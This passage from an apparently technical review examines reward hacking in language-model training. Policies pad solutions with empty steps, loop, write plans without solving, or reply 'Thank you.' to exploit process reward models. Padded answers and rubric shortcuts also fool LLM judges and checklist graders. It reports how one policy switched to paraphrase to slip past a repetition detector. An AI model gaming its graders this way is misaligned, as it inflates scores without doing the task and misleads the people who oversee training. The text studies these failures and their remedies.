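In that version, the solutions grew much longer and the number of steps rose sharply. Neither happened when the policy earned points only for correct answers. One sample answers the question "What is the 10-th term in 1,3,9,15,25,35, ...?" Its first four steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and "Plug numbers into formula". They scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, although they only name the stages of a solution without carrying any of them out. Later steps shrink to single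 words such as "Ready", which scored 0.12, and "nothing", which scored 0.13. A lone emoji scored 0.20. The whole response earned 146.42 points. A correct answer would have contributed only 5 of those, and no step can score above 1, so the response must have had at least 142 steps.

After one pass through the training data, the policy solved 11.2% of the test problems, compared with 24.9% for the untrained model and 30.6% for a policy trained on correct answers alone. The 11.2% figure comes from early in training because accuracy fell further as training continued.

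The penalty for diverging from the starting model did not prevent any of this, although it was two and a half times as strong as the penalty that Singhal and colleagues say kept their policy from repeating itself. A response that had become a million times more likely would have lost only about 1.4 points, which is less than the combined score of two well-rated steps.

### What different scoring rules paid for padding

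The same researchers then measured score inflation directly by padding worked solutions in three ways and subtracting the original solution's total from each padded version's total. In their example, a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards among brothers, the first version ends with nonsense lines such as "Step done." and "Step end." The second repeats a middle step several times, and the third repeats the last sentence, "The answer is: 110."

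Adding up the step scores gave the versions with nonsense lines and a repeated middle step much higher totals than the original. Subtracting a penalty for each step gave the same result, presumably because the padding still added more to the score than the penalty removed. Averaging the step scores failed on the third version, which repeated the last sentence. With enough copies, it scored higher than the original.

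An average rises whenever a new step scores above the current average. If four steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.60, their average is 0.88. Ten more steps at 0.98 raise it to 0.95, because the weak step is still there but counts for less.

Policies also learn to exploit this weakness during training. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that weighted the average step score at 40% and a verdict on the whole solution at 60%. The policies learned to break simple operations into many sub-steps, and the reward and the number of steps rose together. For example, a solution with four right steps and one wrong one averages 0.80. If the policy splits each right step into five, the average rises to 20/21, or 0.95, even if no step repeats another word for word.

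*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that was learning to be a grader. The model wrote critiques of responses and earned a process reward for matching human critiques. At first, the researchers measured only the share of human critiques that it matched, and the model began writing far too many. They switched to a measure that also counts the share of the model's critiques that match a human one. Late in a long run, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. Repetition could raise the share of the model's critiques that match if the comparison counts every copy. If two of four critiques match, the share is 50%, but writing each matching critique three times makes it six out of eight, or 75%. To fix this, the researchers had the model that compares critiques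 check for repeated arguments first.

### Four ways to stop paying for extra steps

Other designs keep the step scores but combine them differently. The table shows the result of each rule for the four-step solution from the start of this section.

| Rule | Four steps | Thirty empty steps added | Thirty copies of the second step added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 3.85 | 7.75 | 32.95 |
| Average | 0.963 | 0.228 | 0.969 |
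| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | −23.1 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Worst step | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Conditional reward | −0.15 | −61.4 | −1.07 |

The last column assumes that every copy keeps the score of 0.97. A real grader might give later copies less.

Gao and colleagues proposed the first two remedies. Clip sets a threshold, η, and never pays for a step:

reward for a step = min( score − η, 0 )

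Under Clip, a step that scores above the threshold η adds 0 to the total, and a step that scores below it subtracts the difference. With η at 0.9, an empty step lowers the total by 0.77, so thirty of them lower it by 23.1. Repeating a correct step leaves the total unchanged. In the synthetic test, the total under Clip kept falling as the padding grew, so at least some of the padding scored below the threshold.

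Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last one gets 0, because the points for a correct answer already cover it. If s₁ is the first step's score and there are K steps, the total is:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s₍K−2₎ − s₍K−1₎) + s₍K−1₎ = s₁

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first score remains in the total. For the original solution, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.96 and 0, which add up to 0.98. With the thirty empty steps, they are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.81, then 28 zeros, then 0.13 and 0, which also add up to 0.98. Under Delta, padding therefore neither raises nor lowers the total reward.

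However, training credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus any points for a correct answer. The last step gets only the points for the answer, so writing one more line before answering still earns slightly more credit than answering at once. The extra credit for any one line can't exceed that line's own score, however much padding follows, and Gao and colleagues saw no collapse with Delta.

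Cheng and colleagues score a solution by its worst step. They point out that developers usually compare the lowest step scores when they use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished solutions, even though training had used the sum. Under the worst-step rule, the first empty step lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.13, and the other 29 don't lower it further. Copies of a correct step don't lower the score.

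In practice, they used a smoothed version of the minimum. It multiplies each step's score by a weight and adds up the results:

weight of a step = e^(−score/T) ÷ the sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps

Low scores get the largest weights, and a smaller T brings the result closer to the true minimum. With T at 0.1, the setting used in most of the experiments, the four-step solution scores 0.960. Adding 30 copies of the second step raises the score to 0.969, so the smoothed version still slightly rewards repeating a good step.

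Conditional reward modeling, the design that Zhang and colleagues proposed, starts from a different question. The grader estimates h, the probability that the solution goes wrong at this step, given that every earlier step was right. The probability that the whole solution is right is then a product:

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h₍K₎)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step can have its own reward, log(1 − h). Since 1 − h is never above 1, the logarithm is never positive and an extra step can never raise the total. With each score in the table taken as a value of 1 − h, the original solution has an S of 0.86 and a total of −0.15. Thirty copies of the second step cut S to 0.34 and the total to −1.07.

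This is the only one of the four remedies that penalizes a repeated correct step in the example; the others just stop rewarding it. But the penalty depends on the grader assigning some risk of harm to each copy. If the grader assigns no risk to repeating a true statement, h is 0 and there is no penalty.

The conditional total is also more informative than Delta's. Terms cancel in both totals, but Delta's reduces to the first step's score, while the conditional total reflects the estimated chance that the whole solution is right.

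When the correct answer is known, a grader can measure progress towards it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer above its highest level so far. A step that adds no new information earns 0. The method also spreads a length penalty over the steps according to how much each contributed.

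### How the remedies did in training

Gao and colleagues trained the same small model with each version of the reward. From the third row on, they added something to the reward for correct answers.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
| --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus a model's estimate that the answer is correct | 30.6% |
| Plus the sum of step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
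| Plus standardized step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Plus standardized step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores with Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

Standardizing the step scores, a common practice, only delayed the collapse, so a short training run could have missed it. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat training on correct answers alone by less than a point. On one of the larger models, the combination scored slightly lower, at 76.0% against 76.4%. The remedies clearly removed the harm, but there is less evidence that the step scores then add much.

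Cheng and colleagues found a bigger benefit from worst-step scoring when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even in a version that also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. With worst-step scoring, the average reached 49.3 using the grader alone and 53.3 with the correct-answer rewards added.

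When the step scores were summed, the policy learned to write plans without solving the problems. The grader gave its highest scores to steps that laid out an approach, and summing widened the gap between those steps and the actual calculations, some of which were wrong. One response to a request to evaluate a trigonometric expression has seven headed steps, the last of which is to add up the results, but it never calculates anything. The steps in Gao and colleagues' sample, such as "Establish formula", are similar. By the definitions used here, this kind of output is closer to filler than to a loop, because the steps would fit many other problems.

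Zhang and colleagues compared their conditional grader with two older designs, giving no reward for correct answers. The older designs were an ordinary process reward model, which judges each step separately, and a model that learns to rank the steps within a solution. Under both, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell and responses grew longer. The policies ended in the near-total repetition described earlier, with repeat scores close to 1. One problem asked how many residents of a town own four kinds of item. The policy set up the problem correctly, then repeatedly wrote a request for the maximum and minimum values of an unrelated function.

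Training stayed stable under the conditional grader. The policy reached 77.8% on a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the two older designs. Cheng and colleagues measured 71.8% for the same starting model, so the older graders seem to have added nothing. A policy trained only on correct answers scored 76.2%, slightly below the one trained with the conditional grader.

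### When extra steps can only cost

Once adding steps stops paying, a policy can exploit the grader by writing fewer of them. Cheng and colleagues met two versions of this.

In the first, the policy wrote one very long step. The grader splits a response into steps at blank lines. One way of calculating the advantage subtracted an average reward at every step, so when two responses had equal scores, the one with more steps got a lower advantage. The policy therefore stopped writing blank lines. One response works through a geometry problem in a single block and gives the length of a line as √545, about 23.3, when the correct length is 30. The researchers avoided this problem by calculating the average per token instead of per step.

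In the second, the policy stopped answering and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This happened in every run that relied on the grader alone, and in the main experiment it began around training step 270. The grader reads from left to right, so when it scores a harmless pleasantry, it can't detect that nothing follows. A single inoffensive line also has no weak step to lower its score. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

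Zhang and colleagues also saw response length collapse when they took the logarithm of the two older graders' scores, which should make every step's reward zero or negative, as in their own design. Accuracy ended up no better than before. Penalizing extra steps is therefore not enough. The conditional grader also learns to make its total match the chance of a correct answer, which should be low for a response that says nothing useful.

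When the researchers replaced log(1 − h) with 1 − h, each step earned a positive reward, so adding steps raised the total and responses should have become longer. They became shorter instead, and the paper doesn't explain why. The way scores are combined determines which responses earn more, but it doesn't fully predict which responses a policy will learn to produce.

### Loops that end in a correct answer

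Rewarding correct answers does not rule out repetition either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined correct-answer rewards with worst-step scores, which counted double. For the first 360 training steps, the wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than the right ones, and training went well. At step 361, some highly repetitive responses reached the correct answer and earned the full reward, and by step 365 training had collapsed.

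The researchers tried giving such responses 0 instead of 1, but this hardly helped. Their detector searched for stretches of text that occur more than once, and the policy learned to switch from loops to restatement, repeating itself in near-synonyms that the detector missed. The process reward model could in principle have detected the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

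*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty for looping, designed for one calculus problem. It says policies often try to "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps that are known to earn it. The grader therefore flags circular reasoning, which lowers the reward by 0.3, but only if the final answer is wrong. A response that loops and still gets the answer right keeps its full score, and such responses set off the collapse in Cheng and colleagues' run.

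### Telling padding from progress

All these rules have to account for longer solutions sometimes being better. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, address this by having a language model find the first mistake in each wrong solution and giving the text before it more credit than the text after it. A solution that gets further before going wrong is usually a better attempt, so a policy should gain something by postponing its first mistake. But it can also postpone the mistake by padding the correct part.

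A setting called λ controls how much credit the model gets for the part of a wrong solution before its mistake. If half the solutions in a group are right, each token in a right solution gets an advantage of 1 and each token after a mistake gets −1, before a small adjustment that centres the values on zero. Each token before the mistake gets 1 when λ is 1, as though the solution had succeeded, and 0 when λ is 0. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters at three settings of λ and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

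| Setting | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No credit for the correct part (ordinary training) | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Giving full credit for the correct part made responses 30% longer than at λ = 0 and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. This is much milder than the collapses under summed scores, and the policy still did better than with ordinary training. Han and colleagues attribute the extra length to the incentive to extend the safe part of a solution before attempting the hard part. They chose λ = 0 for their main experiments. They also treat any response that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first word, because the judge might otherwise credit long, error-free reasoning that never finishes.

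They argue that no formula alone can distinguish padding the correct part of a solution, which is reward hacking, from extending it with text that advances the solution, which is the intended effect. Both add tokens in the same place, so only the judge can tell them apart.

Their judge's instructions do this for only some kinds of padding. If the reasoning gets stuck or starts repeating itself, the judge should mark that point as the first mistake, so a loop earns nothing from there on. But the instructions for mathematics also tell the judge never to flag a step that is "merely unnecessary, verbose, or informal", and to give the benefit of the doubt when unsure. These rules protect sound solutions that are wordy or unusual, but they also let a policy add restatement and filler to the correct part of a solution, as long as the result doesn't read like a loop.

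## Language-model judges shown copied and padded answers

Stronger LLM judges can mostly tell that a second copy of an answer adds nothing to the first. In tests of GPT-4 and later models, duplicating an answer lowered its average score or its chance of winning a comparison. Weaker judges have preferred the duplicated answers, and some capable judges still tend to prefer a longer version of an answer that is meant to contain no new facts.

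### Essay-scoring software

Testing companies used computers to grade essays long before LLM judges existed, and many of their programs relied on features that are easy to count. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the US National Council of Teachers of English, some systems judged how well an essay developed its ideas by the length and number of sentences in each paragraph. Repeating a sentence would affect those measures as much as adding a new one of the same length.

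Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that they expected e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's essay grader, to score higher or lower than the essays deserved. Human readers graded the same essays. According to NCTE's summary of the results, human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. It scored essays too high more often than too low. Some essays that got e-rater's top score of 6 but very low scores from human readers repeated whole paragraphs. E-rater probably did better on ordinary essays, which aren't written to fool it.

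The testing service changed later versions of e-rater to flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters, according to a chapter by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), also called *Stumping e-rater*. A training run produces too many responses to send the flagged ones to human raters.

Graders built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can have the same flaw. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) cite an experiment in which Ravindran and Choi gave one such grader responses followed by full copies of themselves. The copies raised the average score by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6, almost a fifth of the range. These graders usually learn from essays scored by people, so if longer essays usually got better marks, the grader can learn to favor length, as a reward model can.

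### A list and its paraphrase

An LLM judge is usually not trained on scored essays, so it relies on its instructions and what it already knows about good writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three judges with padded lists and found that this knowledge and the instructions were not enough to protect two of them.

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The researchers picked 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information, then inserted the new list before the original one. For example, an answer with five tips for saving energy would become an answer with ten, including both "turn off lamps you aren't using" and "switch off unused lights". A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

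Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%, but the gap between GPT-4 and the other two is much too large to be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the three judges pairs of identical answers, and all three always called a tie. They could therefore recognize exact copies, but two of them failed to mark down an answer that repeated its own points in different words. The test doesn't show whether these two failed to detect the repetition or detected it and still preferred the longer list.

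GPT-4 could identify repetition when it was obvious. In one example from the paper, a user asks for three ways in which a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. A weak model answers with three variations on "increasing the money supply". GPT-4 criticizes this answer as repetitive and prefers another that gives three real examples.

Judges of that period also had strong position biases, which can distort a test like this one. When the researchers showed Claude-v1 two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times in only 24% of cases, and in 75% it favored whichever came first. GPT-4 was consistent in 65%. If a tester always puts the padded answer first, a judge that favors the first answer will appear to prefer padding. Zheng and colleagues recommend running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice.

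### Length and the amount of information

Judges may prefer longer answers because longer answers usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, build a theory of judges' preferences on this idea. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It covers traits such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the researchers measure by its entropy. An answer's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge rates its quality higher than a rival answer's.

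In information theory, the easier a word is to predict, the less information it carries, so the copied words in He and colleagues' loops carried almost none. A full duplicate should likewise leave the information mass unchanged, and it can hardly make the answer more desirable. The theory therefore predicts that an answer followed by copies of itself will win at most half of its comparisons with the plain answer, and fewer than half if the judge dislikes repetition.

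Hu and colleagues tested this on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, which are everyday requests to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote the standard answers and also served as the judge. When the researchers repeated each answer three times, the win rate fell below 50%, as predicted. The result was similar with Llama3-70B as the judge. But Llama3-8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters, favored the repeated answers.

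The theory doesn't easily explain that last result, because no judge should prefer a copied answer if it contains no more information and is no more desirable. The definitions could allow for it, since both quantities are "as evaluated by" a particular judge, and a weak judge might count the same fact three times. But the researchers calculate entropy from the text alone, so their measurement can't predict which judges will make this mistake.

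Desirability is also hard to define. Hu and colleagues attribute the copies' losses to reduced consistency, although three identical passages can't contradict one another. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 penalized the copies for wasting the reader's time. The theory suggests that duplicates won't help an answer with a competent judge, but it doesn't predict how much they will hurt it.

Its prediction for restatement is less clear. A rephrased list uses new words, which may raise the answer's entropy even though the reader learns nothing new. The researchers tested filler and irrelevant text more directly. They told GPT-4 to fill its answers with trivial information and unrelated anecdotes, and kept the average information mass close to that of the standard answers. These answers won far fewer than half of their comparisons. However, GPT-4 wrote them from scratch and was told to stray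 from the topic, so they may have lost partly because they left out useful content.

The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the same prompts at five different lengths. The table compares these answers with the standard ones, which averaged 364 words and had an entropy of 0.569.

| Requested length in words | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
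| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Each step up in length added less information than the one before, and the last step lowered the win rate. Many everyday requests don't need 900 words, so GPT-4 probably padded some answers to reach the requested length. As a judge, it still chose these answers over the standard ones two times out of three.

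People shared much of this preference for longer answers. Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work in technology and know language models well make the same comparisons. When GPT-4 was told to write a detailed answer, the participants preferred it to GPT-4's standard answer 61.6% of the time, and GPT-4 as a judge did so 65.8% of the time. When it was told to be concise, the figures were 10.8% and 16.0%. A judge that prefers detailed answers is therefore not necessarily wrong.

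One case is closer to padding. The user had asked whether a rude tweet was offensive, and the researchers produced a redundant answer of more than 575 words. GPT-4 preferred it to a reply of about 200 words, but the people preferred the shorter reply. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 makes such mistakes.

Comparing an answer with a padded copy of itself is easy because the two appear side by side. In training, a judge more often scores a response alone or compares it with a different response. A win rate also measures only how often the padded version wins, not how far its score moves.

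### Four additions to short exam answers

Walsh and Ivan measured the change in score directly, using a grader that reads one response at a time. The responses come from a test of students' personal and professional skills. In one question, two friends, Kendra and Alex, are leading a group project. Kendra wants a strict schedule, but Alex worries that it will damage the group's trust. The student has to explain how they could have worked better with the group on a realistic plan, and a good answer shows an understanding of collaboration.

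The grader uses a language model from the GPT-5 series to check the response for particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression formula then weights the features and combines them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system from 26,571 responses that trained human raters had scored, and they report that it performs about as well as those raters.

For the padding test, they divided the range of scores into ten bands and drew up to two responses at random from each band for each of the 30 questions. This gave them 545 responses from 318 students, covering the whole range from poor to excellent. They then made four new versions of every response by adding text at the end:

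- a full copy of the response
- a sentence that names the skill, such as "This question is designed to assess collaboration"
- a summary of the scenario in new words
- a formulaic sentence in which the student promises to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner"

The effect size in the table is Cohen's d, the average change divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

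| Text added | Average words | Average score | Effect size (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| Copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.16) |
| Name of the skill | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) |
| Summary of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| Formulaic sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |

Copying the response lowered the average score by 0.29 points, whereas Ravindran and Choi found a rise of 0.93 on a slightly wider scale. Walsh and Ivan suggest that the copy made the response less clear. The grader's design may also help, since a second copy shows no new behavior. Walsh and Ivan present the result as a contrast between systems that use large language models and those that don't, but the distinction is unclear because the title of Ravindran and Choi's paper also describes its subject as LLM-based scoring.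 What a grader learned and how it converts its assessment into a score may matter more than whether it is called LLM-based.

Adding the summary of the scenario made responses 77% longer but had no measurable effect on the score. A grader with a general length bias would have raised the score, so this is good evidence that the system doesn't reward length for its own sake.

The formulaic sentence was the only addition that raised the average score. It counts as filler as defined here because it would suit almost any workplace conflict. A respectful manner is part of what the test measures, and Walsh and Ivan accept that the sentence adds something relevant, but the student only claims to behave this way without showing how they would do so in this situation. The spread of the scores also shrank from 1.17 to 1.02, more than with any other addition, most likely because the sentence helped weak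 answers more than strong ones, which had little room to improve.

A rise of 0.17 points is small. In another experiment in the same paper, Walsh and Ivan randomly corrupted 10% of the characters in each response, and the average score rose by 0.10, although misspellings can't have improved the content. Part of the formulaic sentence's gain could be the same kind of noise. If the gain is real, a policy could still learn to exploit it. Walsh and Ivan did not test responses that combine several formulaic sentences.

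The averages also don't show how many individual responses scored higher after each addition. Copying could have lowered most scores and raised some. Reinforcement learning would favor the kinds of copied response that scored higher, so a policy could learn to copy even if copying lowers the average score.

Walsh and Ivan also tested irrelevant text by pairing unchanged responses with the wrong questions. When the new question tested a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. When it tested the same skill, the average fell only to 2.38, so the responses kept about two-thirds of the points they had earned above the minimum of 1. An answer about collaboration in one situation can apparently earn a fair amount of credit in another. That is reasonable for a test of general skills, but it could also let students earn credit with memorized answers.

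The results come from one grader and one test, and both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test. The responses were also very short, and a duplicate is easier to spot in 107 words than in a long report, where Fan and colleagues found that judges often miss subtle redundancy. Walsh and Ivan warn that graders built on less capable models may behave differently.

### Answers expanded without new facts

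Exact copies are the easiest kind of padding to recognize. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested something harder, using five judges and 50 questions about mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question and then a version with more detail and elaboration but no new factual content. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. The judges could choose either answer or call a tie, and Soumik scored them like this:

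length score = share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer − share where it chose the shorter one

A judge would score +1 if it always chose the longer answer and 0 if it called every pair a tie, which Soumik considers the correct verdict.

A second test checked whether the judges could recognize answers that really were more complete. Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length. Here a good judge should choose the longer answer.

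| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | Length score, step-by-step reasoning | Length score, combined prompt | Complete answer chosen over cut one, plain prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

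With the plain prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answers. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and Claude and GPT-4o may have had no preference. Claude's score comes from choosing the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, and with 50 pairs the margin of error can be as large as 0.28 in either direction.

The cut answers help to interpret the low scores, because a judge that favored short answers would have chosen the cut versions, and neither Claude nor GPT-4o did. The cut answers help much less with the high scores, because a judge that chose only by length would also pick the complete answer every time. The scores on the expanded answers are better evidence against a pure length preference, since no judge came close to +1.

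Soumik's summaries of these results conflict. In the abstract and conclusion, as in the table, three judges preferred longer answers, one preferred shorter ones and one was neutral. But the list of main claims at the start of the results section states that all five preferred concise answers. Soumik mentions correcting an earlier calculation that had confused an answer's length with its position, so this claim may predate the correction.

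A larger problem with treating these scores as a measure of padding is that the instruction to add no new facts doesn't guarantee that the extra words are empty. Explaining a step in a calculation adds no fact, but it may help a reader who didn't follow the step. In creative writing, which supplied ten of the 50 questions, the instruction hardly limits anything, and a judge may have good reason to prefer a 178-word story to a 64-word one. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded version was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer.

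Human verdicts on the same pairs would show how much of Llama's +0.44 is a fault. Soumik compared human and model verdicts on formatting, using 30 pairs of answers with the same content. Two people chose the version with headings, bullet points and bold type 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. That preference could also affect a padding test if the added text has more formatting than the original.

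Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so all five judges are now old models. But their scores show that length preference doesn't simply decrease as models become more capable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were both leading models at the time, but their scores were 0.52 apart.

Better prompts did not remove the preference either. One prompt had the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict. The combined prompt added five criteria, and each comparison was run in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differed. On a separate set of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But it also raised the length scores of Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama and GPT-4o. Choosing a prompt only for its agreement with people could therefore produce a judge that favours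 long answers more strongly.

One possible reason is that careful reasoning makes a judge more decisive. On the MT-Bench comparisons, Claude called 24% of pairs a tie with the plain prompt and only 4% with step-by-step reasoning. A judge with a slight preference for length will show it more when it calls fewer ties. But this can't explain GPT-4o's move from −0.04 to +0.26, because GPT-4o called more ties when it reasoned step by step. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. The criteria in the combined prompt could easily have this effect, because they include completeness and depth of reasoning but not brevity.

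## Graders that tick off a checklist or count points

A rubric grader gives no extra credit for duplicated text, because a response can meet each yes-or-no criterion only once. But it does give credit for any sentence that meets another criterion, even if the sentence barely helps the reader. Policies trained on rubrics have learned to write much longer answers, and judges without the rubric often rate these below the original answers. When a grader counts claims instead, a response can raise its score by repeating a correct one.

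### What a checklist pays for

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the rubric reward in a form that allows for both good and bad features:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

A checklist grader gives a higher score for meeting more criteria, but not for repeating text. Suppose a rubric has ten desirable criteria of equal weight and an answer meets six of them, for a score of 0.6. Pasting a second copy of the answer underneath leaves the score at 0.6, because it still meets the same six. Adding "Always consult a qualified professional" might meet a seventh criterion and raise the score to 0.7. A paragraph that meets no criterion doesn't lower the score, because none of the ten criteria concerns clutter.

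A developer can add an eleventh criterion of equal weight, "The answer is padded or repetitive", and give the point to answers that don't meet it. The original answer then scores 7/11, or 0.64, and the duplicated one scores 6/11, or 0.55. But an answer whose padding meets two more criteria scores 8/11, or 0.73, even without that point. The penalty works only if it is larger than the most that padding can add to the score.

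Duplicates in the rubric can do more harm than duplicates in the response. If three of ten equally weighted criteria require a clear structure in slightly different words, one set of tidy headings could earn 0.3 out of 1. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that large rubric collections contain many generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur from prompt to prompt. A policy that learns a shortcut for meeting one of these criteria can reuse it wherever the criterion appears.

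The argument about duplicates assumes yes-or-no criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that a criterion can also describe several levels of performance. A judge that grades "discusses the risks" from 0 to 4 might give a longer discussion a higher mark, so repetition could again raise the score somewhat.

### Graders that count claims

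Some graders split a response into separate claims and use the share that are true as the score. A response with ten claims, six of them true, scores 0.6. If the response repeats one of the true claims ten more times, 16 of its 20 claims are true and the score rises to 0.8. The table compares this rule with the ten-criterion checklist.

| Change to the response | Checklist | Share of claims that are true | Same, with repeated claims merged |
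| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One true claim repeated ten more times | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Whole response copied once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One true stock sentence that meets a seventh criterion | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ten new claims, true but trivial | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Copying the whole response doubles both the true and the false claims, so the share of true claims stays the same. A test that used only full duplicates would miss the problem. Merging repeated claims removes the gain from repetition if the grader also recognizes reworded claims, but merging doesn't help with trivial claims. An answer about why ice floats could add that ice is cold, that water is wet and that lakes contain water, which are all true and all different. The grader would also have to check whether each claim is useful to the reader.

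The model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that learned to write identical critiques was trained on a score of this kind. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's critiques that match a human one (P) with the share of the human critiques that the model matched (R).

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The model earned a bonus if its verdict was correct and F1 was above 0.5. In the earlier example, writing each matching critique three times raised P from 0.5 to 0.75. If R is 0.5, this raises F1 from 0.5 to 0.6, which is above the bonus threshold.

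Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples in the main experiments came with human critiques, however. A second model predicted the reward for the rest, and it may have been this model that overrated the repeated critiques.

The repair changed the instructions for comparing critiques. The language model that makes the comparison now first checks whether the critique repeats a point. If it does, all three scores are 0 and nothing is counted. The second model learns from these scores throughout training, so it should pick up the penalty too. A single repeated point now removes the whole bonus, which is much harsher than merging, where the copy just earns nothing. That may suit a short critique, but it would be too strict for a long report with a closing summary.

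### A policy trained on medical checklists

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with group relative policy optimization to answer medical questions and, in separate runs, science questions. Each question had its own rubric, averaging about 26 criteria in the medical sample they analysed. The model generated 16 responses to each question, and training made five passes through the data.

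The researchers ran the experiment with two graders. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The better one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) played no part in training.

The panel compared responses to 500 questions from the starting model and from the medical policy trained with the better grader. The three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

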